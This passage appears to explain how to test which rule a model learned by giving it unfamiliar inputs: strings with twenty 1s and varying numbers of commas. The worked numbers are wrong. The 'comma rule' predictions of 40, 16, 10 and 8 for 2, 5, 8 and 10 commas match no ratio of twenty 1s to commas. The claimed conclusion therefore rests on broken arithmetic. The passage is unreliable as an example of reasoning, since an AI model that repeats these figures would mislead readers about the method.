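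All these inputs differ from the training data, so the model may give an answer that none of the rules predicts. One wrong answer that fits a rule is weak evidence, and several across different inputs are stronger. With twenty 1s and 2, 5, 8 or 10 commas, the comma rule predicts 40, 16, 10 and 8, respectively. A model that gives all four answers almost certainly measures the number of 1s relative to the number of commas.
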